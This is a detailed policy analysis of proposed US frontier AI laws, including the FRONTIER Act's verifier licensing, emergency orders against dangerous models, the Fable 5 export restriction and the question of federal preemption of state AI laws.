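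The threat of lawsuits would do little to discipline verifiers. The July text makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but this immunity removes most of their accountability in court. Without the immunity, though, most firms might refuse a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them.

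The November revision would have the government assign evaluators, according to Trahan's 19 November account. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for such a change. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

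Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories themselves polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Assessing AI also takes far more judgement than measuring smoke from a chimney. But the result supports assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund. If officials picked assessors case by case, an administration could send lenient ones to companies it liked and hostile ones to companies it disliked.

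Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to do the assessments itself at first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for assessments does not yet exist and will take time to develop. In ARI's view, the government could hand over the work gradually as the market matures, but it should approve every private assessor and keep the power to act when one fails. Khan also thinks that, with so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

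The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and put it in charge of licensing auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. The July text instead assigns licensing to the Under Secretary's unfunded office.

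King prefers that CAISI remain a technical body that supplies test methods to IVOs and officials but does not regulate. That would keep it on good terms with the companies whose models it needs to study. Under OpenAI's intermediate proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. Khan notes that a developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Her criticism also applies to ARI's plan, because an understaffed government assessor would either delay every release or approve models it had barely examined.

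### What follows a bad finding

Bullock explains that under the June draft, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But a developer that hired an auditor and provided its records might not have had to act on the auditor's recommendations.

The July text adds deadlines but doesn't close this gap, because a developer that plans to do very little can still meet them by reporting on time. If an IVO delivered a critical report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of that response, and by 31 March the developer would have to send the results to the Under Secretary and publish a summary. The Under Secretary could then order another assessment. A developer that misses any of these deadlines faces the same daily fines as one that publishes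 its framework late.

One clause does require the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and an official might try to use it to make developers repair their safeguards. But a court could easily conclude that Congress had not granted that power, because the clause appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and ignoring a recommendation is not listed as an offence for which a developer can be fined.

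Companies therefore still have an incentive to promise little. A company that keeps every promise in a weak framework faces no fine, even if its IVO says the framework is inadequate.

The exception is for emergencies. An IVO that finds a model so poorly protected that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then restrict the model. Restricting a model is a poor remedy for ordinary failings. If too many employees can copy a model's weights, for example, the company should be made to limit their access, because suspending the model would punish customers who had nothing to do with the problem.

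The November revision would fill the gap with corrective orders, backed by penalties and the courts. Officials could order the company to restrict access to the weights by a set date and fine it if it did not. The full text will have to specify who issues an order, how a company can appeal, and whether it can keep using the model in the meantime. It also needs a clearer adequacy standard, because a company facing a fine would have a strong incentive to argue that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

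### The order against Fable 5

The federal government has already restricted a frontier model without any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. As Bullock explains, the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, because a service with very many users has no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

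Export controls govern which goods, software and technical knowledge can go abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was probably the legal basis here. The Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review.

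The law was awkward to use against an online AI service. Since 2009 the department has advised that providing remote computing is not in itself an export of software, because the software stays on the provider's machines. Similarly, a model's weights normally stay with the developer when a customer asks it a question and receives an answer. The government would therefore have had to argue that the answers, or access to the model, counted as controlled technology. Bullock calls the authority potentially questionable and objects that Anthropic received no due process.

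People also disagreed about whether the order was necessary. The government acted over a security vulnerability, and Bullock says that whether it acted wisely depends on whom one believes about how serious the flaw was. Much of the online argument was about the administration's motives and the conduct of Anthropic's executives. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu treats the restriction as evidence of how dangerous the models' hacking abilities had become.

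The order's duration was another weakness. Export restrictions usually last until the government lifts them, and neither Lieu's office nor ARI gives an end date for this one. ARI also says the administration asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It describes the two actions together as a de facto licensing scheme, in which a company needs the government's consent to release a model but no law sets the conditions.

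### How an emergency order would work

The July text would explicitly allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must first issue a written, reasoned finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department has published relevant methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them before the finding is made and include the results. CAISI could supply those methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

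The July text sets a weaker test for "imminent" than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be years away. A model could satisfy its IVO because its benefits outweigh its risks and still qualify for an emergency order. Courts would probably give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

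The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It can be much narrower than a shutdown. For a model like Fable 5, the Secretary could have restricted only its advanced cyber functions, or allowed access only with a specified filter.

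The following timetable assumes that the July text was already law on 12 June and that Anthropic requested a hearing on the last permitted day.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves a provisional order | None | 12 June |
| Congress receives a copy | 3 days | 15 June |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service | 22 June |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after the request | 22 July |
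| Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | 45 days after service | 27 July |
| Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue | 20 October, if issued on 22 July |

A developer can shorten the process by asking for a hearing sooner, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if no final order has followed. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and must answer within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted.

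At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a low standard of proof. The Secretary issues the order and also makes the final decision on whether it was justified, with the option of choosing a hearing officer.

Developers can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The district court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Judges would ask whether the order was lawful and reasonably explained, without deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is.

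Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a judge to examine the evidence. Rivals can catch up within weeks, as GPT-5.5 did with Mythos on one cyber test, so a developer could lose its whole lead during a suspension of that length.

Defying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. A company that barely meets the revenue test for the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could not profitably ignore an order. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 7 percent of daily revenue, and the criminal penalties might matter more.

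An order extends to fine-tuned copies and, unless it provides otherwise, to models trained later in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This partly closes the gap for distilled models, which can escape the Act's other duties. Orders work poorly for open-weight models because they bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and acts independently.

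The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the June order against Fable 5 rested substantially on that ground, it would have been unenforceable under this rule, and Anthropic could have sued at once. The government could try to avoid the rule by citing espionage or some other danger. The rule would do little about informal requests such as the one to OpenAI, since a company that wants good relations with the government may comply with unenforceable requests.

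### The AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI outline

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence before acting. According to Lieu's office, the department could slow a model down, limit access to it or shut it down completely, depending on the severity of the threat. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the July text's figure.

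The bill would require companies to prepare for a shutdown by maintaining the technical means to stop a model, cut off users' access and suspend risky accounts. The July text has no such requirement, so an emergency order could reach a company that does not know how to stop thousands of running agents quickly. The bill would also require companies to preserve model weights and activity records for investigators after an incident. Both duties would be worth adding to the FRONTIER Act, whichever department holds the shutdown power.

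But the July text, unlike Lieu's bill, covers unreleased models, so a company could face an emergency order before it has any customers.

The two bills also conflict. Under the July text, no other law authorises such restrictions unless it expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, a developer could argue that Homeland Security's orders were unenforceable. Courts might let the later law prevail, but they might not decide this until an emergency was under way. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends, and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January, so the sponsors have reason to resolve the conflict soon.

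The full title of the SAFE AI Act outline, released by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office on 19 November, includes "Federal Evaluations", which suggests a larger role for government testing than the July text gives it. The bill text will have to specify whether a model that fails an evaluation can still go on sale, and how a developer could contest the result. If the government could use an evaluation to delay a release, the evaluation would work more like a licence; otherwise it would resemble OpenAI's proposal.

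### Should the government have this power?

The first argument for an emergency power to stop dangerous models is speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, which is too short for Congress to pass a law or an agency to write a regulation. Disclosure and audits also do little to stop a developer that understands the danger and goes ahead anyway. Outside groups with different interests have asked for such a power. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan in November that would let the government halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

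The government issued the Fable 5 order against a model it considered dangerous even though Congress had written no law for the purpose. A statute requiring written reasons, expiry dates and court review would restrain officials more than export controls do, so it should also appeal to people who distrust regulators. ARI makes a clear procedure for restricting models one of its minimum conditions for a federal law, partly to keep enforcement from depending on political whims.

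Opponents can reply that the July text leaves much room for political influence. One Cabinet member would decide whether a company could sell its most valuable product, on preliminary evidence and with no ordinary court review for up to 45 days. The Under Secretary advising on the decision would owe the job to the same person. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever that inquiry finds, the arrangement would depend heavily on public confidence in one official.

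A mistaken order would also harm people outside the company. Software companies such as Mozilla use these models to find and fix flaws, and a suspension could leave those flaws unfixed while attackers switched to a foreign or open-weight model. According to Lieu's office, the Trump administration objects more broadly that heavy restrictions could weaken American companies against their competitors. An emergency power that officials rarely use would do little to weaken them, though investors might still worry about it.

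The opposite danger is that the Secretary does not use the power when it is needed. The July text requires an IVO to refer the matter but does not require the Secretary to act on it, so a Secretary who doubts the risks could do nothing. The bill gives Congress a copy of every order within three days, but it does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about a referral that led to no order. Requiring the Secretary to send a short written explanation to the committees that receive the orders would make inaction harder to hide.

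These objections are mostly reasons to change the procedure. Aviation law offers a useful model for adding early review. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days, and the revocation normally stays in force while it decides. The FRONTIER Act could give developers the same right before a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private. The government could still act immediately against a dangerous model, and a developer with a good case would wait about a week for an independent decision instead of more than a month.

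## How a federal law can leave room for state laws

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires frameworks, audits and incident reports that overlap with duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill with no clause on state law, judges would have to decide which state duties survived. The sponsors of every recent proposal have therefore written such a clause or promised one. The clause needs careful wording because the Supreme Court has blocked state claims that a federal statute appeared to protect.

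### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars states from adding to the federal requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. Lawyers in these cases argue mostly about which state laws the statute's wording covers.

Even without a preemption clause, a federal law can displace state law by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. This is called field preemption, and it invalidates even state laws that match the federal one. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry registration papers, although federal law already required them to carry the papers. A developer could argue that licensed verifiers and emergency orders occupy the field of frontier safety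 in the same way. That argument would be weak against the July text, which lists the powers states keep, because Congress would evidently expect states to go on regulating.

Conflict preemption takes two forms. In the simpler one, nobody can obey both laws. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model while a state law required its developer to keep providing it to hospitals, the federal suspension would override the state law. In the other form, called obstacle preemption, a company can obey both laws, but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve.

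An executive order or agency statement cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress. President Trump's order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

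In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only with power Congress has given it, which supports EPIC's general point. But a frontier statute would give the Commerce Department that power. Valid regulations from the new Under Secretary would override conflicting state rules, so a floor has to limit preemption by the regulations as well as by the statute.

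### How a savings clause can fail

Alexis Geier hit a tree while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. Federal regulators had required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of each manufacturer's 1987 cars. The federal statute had a savings clause, under which meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from liability at common law, the law that judges develop case by case.

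In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Honda by five votes to four. It held that the savings clause kept lawsuits like Geier's outside the statute's express preemption clause but left ordinary conflict preemption in place. The Department of Transportation had sought a mix of restraint systems, introduced gradually, and a state rule requiring an airbag in every such car would have obstructed that plan.

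*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited when a federal rule can block state lawsuits despite a savings clause. A passenger had died in a minivan seat with only a lap belt, and federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The Court let the family's suit go ahead, without dissent, because preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the rule. Regulators had left the choice open largely because of cost.

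The July text also gives developers choices, including what risk thresholds to set. Suppose that after an attack, victims sue a developer for negligence and argue that a careful company would have set a stricter threshold. The bill's savings clause protects generally applicable laws, and negligence law applies to everybody. But the developer would cite *Geier* and say that Congress deliberately left thresholds to developers under expert supervision. The victims would cite *Williamson* and have the better argument, because nothing in the July text makes a variety of thresholds a goal.

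In the version the U.S. House of Representatives published, the savings clause covers only "this section", the one on state law. It does not address whether the sections on frameworks, verification and emergency orders might displace state law by implication. Changing "section" to "Act" would help but might not be enough, since Geier's suit was preempted despite a savings clause. A safer clause would add that federal law displaces a state duty only if a developer cannot comply with both laws.

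Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, told a December panel that a strong federal law could set a common standard and leave direct conflicts with state laws to ordinary conflict preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But under *Geier*, ordinary conflict preemption can also override state laws that obstruct a federal law's goals. Butler's approach would protect states much better if Congress limited preemption to cases where nobody can obey both laws.

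### The June draft's three-year bar

In the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), the clause comes under the heading "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as turning leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. If the clause displaced only state laws of those kinds, states would lose little. Bullock calls such limited displacement "one-to-one preemption" and considers it a reasonable compromise, but he doubts a court would read the clause so narrowly.

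The clause's key phrase is "specifically regulating the development". Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. The draft exempts generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

According to Bullock, no existing federal statute uses "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. It is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the subject. But it seems broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal junk email law, which covers only state laws that name the subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, however the state describes it.

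His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for slaughterhouse operations, but California argued that its ban regulated only sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. If it were allowed, the Court said, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

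By the same reasoning, a state that banned the sale of chatbots trained in a certain way would be regulating training. Bullock lists several laws that he thinks the June clause would almost certainly displace:

- Texas's AI law, which among other things forbids developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material;
- California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's earlier law on algorithmic bias;
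- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

Bullock partly acknowledges a weak point in this argument. The clause in the meat case was broader. It had no word like "specifically", and a court could read that word as exempting laws aimed mainly at something else. But much of his list doesn't depend on how a court reads it. Texas's ban names development, so it would be preempted even if judges looked only at the wording. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so even the sponsor did not read the clause as one-to-one.

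Whether courts judge a state law by its wording or its effect matters most for child-safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which Bullock puts in the uncertain group. These laws place duties on companies that operate chatbots. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court that followed *Harris* might treat the law as regulating development, but if a filter added after release were enough, the exemption for post-deployment activities should protect the law from preemption. The outcome could therefore depend on expert evidence about how well filters work.

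DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) was less specific about the clause's reach, concluding that the clause could preempt several state laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states warned in a June letter that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Bullock worries more about the clause's effect on laws that do not exist yet, because states would probably want to respond to more capable models in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

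### The July text's three subjects

The July text bars states from imposing new duties in only three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June bar, this one has no expiry date, and it applies to cities and counties too.

The three subjects do not include direct safety rules. A state could not make a developer publish its biological test results, but it might be able to forbid the release of any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen. As long as the developer did its own testing, that law would require no disclosure, outside audit or report. A developer would surely argue that the law obstructs the federal scheme, because it would be far more demanding than the laws the clause bars. Whistleblower protections also fall outside the three subjects, so those in the California and Illinois laws should survive.

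Elsewhere, the clause may reach further than its sponsors intended. It protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, whether or not the model exceeds 10^26 operations. This matters for specialised tools such as Evo 2, the DNA model, which the Act would not regulate. If a state required outside checks on biological design tools, their developers could argue that the clause forbids it. If they succeeded, the tools would have neither federal nor state oversight. The state could reply that the clause concerns "catastrophic risks", a term the bill limits to frontier models. The state's reading is more convincing, but replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" throughout the clause would remove the ambiguity.

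The part on incident reporting has a similar problem. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and only some of the examples that follow mention catastrophic harm. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring the maker of a companion app to report that its chatbot had encouraged adults to harm themselves. A separate exception protects state laws on harm to minors, but there is no equivalent exception for adults.

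### Whether "new" spares laws already in force

The July text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. It does not specify the baseline for deciding whether an obligation is new.

California could argue that SB 53's duties date from January 2026, so they would not be new when Congress passed the bill. The word "new" should have some effect, and the most natural reading is that it spares older laws. If the sponsors had wanted to remove every extra state duty, they could have barred requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, as the meat inspection law does.

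A developer would reply that "new" means new compared with the federal duties. The clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it applies to existing statutes. The July summary from Rep. Trahan's office also names the three state frontier laws as the clause's target. Congress has previously used a cutoff date to spare existing laws. When it limited state rules on credit reporting in 1996, it exempted certain Massachusetts and California provisions by name, and the Massachusetts exemption covered the law as it stood on 30 September of that year.

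Neither side has a decisive argument. Even if the clause preempted only later laws, the word "enforce" would still have a use, because a state might pass such a law in defiance of the ban and try to enforce it. A summary from one sponsor's office carries little weight with judges who start from the text. The sponsors clearly meant to displace the three laws, but the clause does not make that clear. The question will stay unsettled unless they amend the clause or a court rules on it.

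Under California's reading, the clause would let the three states keep their laws but not strengthen them on these subjects, and the other 47 could not copy them. Hardly anyone in the debate has asked for that. SB 53 is drafted more clearly, because it overrides local rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk only if a city or county adopted them on or after 1 January 2025.

### The November floor and the conditional alternatives

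Broadband Breakfast says Trahan's November revision would spare state laws that are "more protective", while Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say it would preempt only less stringent ones. The difference could matter for a state law that is neither stronger nor weaker, such as one that repeats the federal rules. The exact test won't be known until the full text appears.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI outline also promise a floor, and they have not published statutory wording either. Beyer said in the release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that they were still seeking advice on the text. They therefore still have time to address implied preemption and define "stronger".

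ARI would accept limited preemption of state laws in exchange for a strong federal law. Its conditions include mandatory standards set by the government, evaluation of models before release, and independent checks. If a federal law failed any of these conditions, ARI believes it should preempt no state law on frontier AI. If it met them all, it could displace state rules only for the specific functions it performs, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting evaluators.

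ARI would also rule out implied preemption, preserve state lawsuits, and deny developers any immunity for complying with the federal rules. That would address *Geier* more fully than the July text does. But ARI's conditions are partly matters of judgement, and a court could not easily decide whether federal standards were strong enough. Congress would have to decide this when it voted, or name an official to certify the standards later.

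Senator Marsha Blackburn's broad draft would also preempt state regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office. The draft leaves most other state laws in place unless they conflict with it. The preemption wording covers more than the July text's three subjects and would also block direct safety rules, such as a state ban on releasing dangerous models.

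### One state law under every clause

Suppose Congress enacts one of these clauses in March 2027, and that autumn a state passes a testing law. The law bars anyone from offering a frontier model to the state's residents until an outside laboratory has tested how much the model helps novices with biological weapons and how well it carries out cyberattacks. The developer must pay for the tests and send the results to the state.

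Under the June draft, the state would argue that it regulates sales, and the developer would cite the slaughterhouse case. The draft defines development to include deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so the developer would very probably win. The state could not enforce its law until March 2030.

The July text covers this law almost word for word. It bars new state requirements for outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, for approval before release, and for giving testers access to a model. The law is new on any reading, because the state passed it after Congress acted. The state could still refuse to buy untested models for its own agencies, since the bill protects state procurement. The state might also forbid hospitals to use untested models, because the bill protects some rules for users. But it protects them only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers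 over evaluation or release, and a court could find that the hospital ban in effect imposes such obligations.

The testing law would probably survive the November revision. The July text has periodic audits and assessments but requires no outside test before each release, so the state's requirement goes further unless the revision adds one. A developer could object that the state's test, though earlier, is less independent, because the state lets companies hire their own evaluators while the revision has the government assign them.

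| Clause | State laws it displaces | The invented testing law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Falls until 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | Falls, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Less protective laws | Probably survives |
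| SAFE AI Act outline | Awaits bill text | Survives if the text matches the sponsors' promises |
| ARI's conditions | Laws on functions that a strong federal system performs | Falls if the federal system is strong and includes testing |
| Blackburn's draft | Regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Falls |

The result is more mixed for a real bill, Utah's HB 286. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that minors could be expected to use, publish a child protection plan. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The July text would bar the requirements for safety plans and incident reports but leave the one for child protection plans and probably the whistleblower provision. A floor might still preempt the incident-reporting requirement, because 15 days is a weaker deadline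 than the federal 72 hours. Keith reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

### Deciding which law is stronger

Comparing safety laws is harder than comparing two minimum wages, but two existing federal laws handle similar problems.

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how hospitals, insurers and others share medical records. A state law that conflicts with the rule stays in force if it is "more stringent", a phrase the regulation defines item by item. A state law is generally more stringent if it forbids a disclosure the federal rule allows, gives patients more access to their own records, or requires longer record-keeping. For anything not listed, the more stringent law is the one that gives the patient more privacy.

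Defining the stronger law as the one that better protects the patient's privacy settles some disputes between laws with different aims. Florida required nursing homes to give a dead resident's records to relatives, such as a surviving spouse, who asked for them. Some homes refused, citing HIPAA. In *OPIS Management Resources* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the federal rule prevailed. The Florida law gave families more rights but the dead resident less privacy, so without that definition both sides could have claimed that their law was stronger.

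HIPAA works less well for people who need to know quickly whether a state law still applies, because no federal office certifies which state laws are more stringent than the federal rule. In 2004 the Texas attorney general published an analysis of how the state's privacy laws fitted with the rule, while hospitals elsewhere have relied on their lawyers. The Florida ruling came ten years after most organisations had to start complying.

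The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must normally grant California a waiver if the state reasonably determines that its standards are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so car makers face at most two sets of rules.

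Judging California's standards as a package, rather than one by one, lets the state trade a looser limit on one pollutant for a stricter limit on another. In *Ford Motor Co. v. EPA* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld a waiver even though California's limit for carbon monoxide was looser than the federal one, because its limit for nitrogen oxides was stricter.

The waiver also makes state law depend on federal politics. In December 2005 California asked for permission to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused under President Bush and agreed under President Obama in 2009, three and a half years after the request. It withdrew a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three more, and California sued. If an AI law had to wait years for a federal waiver, it could be obsolete before it took effect.

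If the federal floor kept the July text's duties, the two methods would have different results for SB 53. A duty-by-duty comparison, as under HIPAA, would preserve California's wider ban on misleading statements and its requirement that frameworks cover risks from internal use, but would replace its 15-day reporting deadline with the federal 72-hour one. A comparison of the laws as packages would preserve or displace all of SB 53, depending on someone's overall impression.

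Comparing state and federal rules duty by duty suits a frontier law better. Developers would have to meet the federal duties anyway, so a state would not need to offset a weak rule with a strong one. The statute should also specify what counts as stronger for each duty: a shorter deadline, more kinds of incident, more models, or a more independent tester.

A federal law needs a separate rule for secrecy, because a state law requiring developers to publish complete biological test results would help the public check on companies but might also help an attacker. The July text lets developers redact such details. Congress could make that redaction rule apply in every state, while letting states exceed the federal minimum on every other duty.

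Congress also has to choose who makes the comparison. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. The Under Secretary could do the same for AI, but then an administration that disliked state regulation could declare every strict state law weak. Judges would be slower but more independent. If Congress chose them, it should let a state enforce its law during the case unless a court orders otherwise. The developer challenging the law would then bear the risk of delay.

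Congress could also avoid most comparisons between state and federal laws by leaving weaker state laws alone, as it did with Georgia's minimum wage. Developers would then have to obey both the federal rules and any state rules, except where obeying both is impossible. The drawback is duplicate paperwork, since a developer would still have to send California a report that federal officials had received 12 days earlier.

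### Avoiding duplicate duties without preemption

California's SB 53 already partly addresses that drawback. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rules, and following them counts as complying with California's. If it breaks them, it also violates California's rules. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules stop qualifying.

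The July text's reporting duty should meet that test, since its deadline is shorter and it covers thefts of model weights even when nobody is injured. California's provision does not require developers to send the federal report to the state as well. A developer whose stolen model injured people could owe reports to federal officials and three states, but it would file only one if every state accepted the federal report. The provision covers only incident reports, so California would still require its own quarterly summaries on internal use. Congress could encourage states to accept federal summaries and audits too by making them at least as informative as the states' own.

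States will be more willing to accept an incident report filed with federal regulators if they can read it. The June draft would have had developers report incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to Trahan's office. Under the July text, only state attorneys general can opt in to receive copies, so California's emergency officials might learn of a dangerous incident only if the attorney general passed the report on. Letting each state choose which office receives the reports would fix this without requiring developers to file another one.

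The July text also lets states help enforce it. A state attorney general who has opted in can sue a developer anywhere in the country for breaking the federal transparency or verification rules, and can seek the same fines and court orders as the US Department of Justice. The state must send the department a copy of its complaint, and the department may join the case. Only the department can enforce emergency orders.

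This arrangement would let states enforce the law under an administration that had little interest in it. An important weakness is that the Justice Department could take over a strong state case and settle it for very little. If the department sues first, no state can sue the same developer over the same violations while that case is open. If the department sues second, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. Requiring a judge to approve any settlement, after hearing from the state, would make it harder for the department to settle for too little.

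State enforcement of a federal rule does not replace a state's power to write its own rules. A state attorney general could sue a company for ignoring its framework but could not require a stronger one.

The June draft's bar on state laws had a sunset clause, so it would have expired after three years, and states could then have again enforced any statutes they had not repealed. Keith reports that Fiefia objected to a three-year bar, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes that bar to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. The July text has no sunset, so Fiefia's objection applies to it even more strongly.

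Temporary preemption also tends to last. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. The 1996 limits on state credit-reporting laws were due to expire at the start of 2004, but Congress removed the expiry date a few weeks beforehand. By the time a federal rule is due to expire, companies have built their business around it and lobby to keep it. Congress could require a public review of how well the federal system works before each extension, though a later Congress could drop that requirement.

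The start date for preemption matters at least as much as the end date. The July text sets no separate start date for its limits on the states, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law. California might lose the power to enforce its framework and reporting rules that day, up to six months before the federal channel for incident reports opened and a year before federal frameworks were due. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, one supporter asks Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

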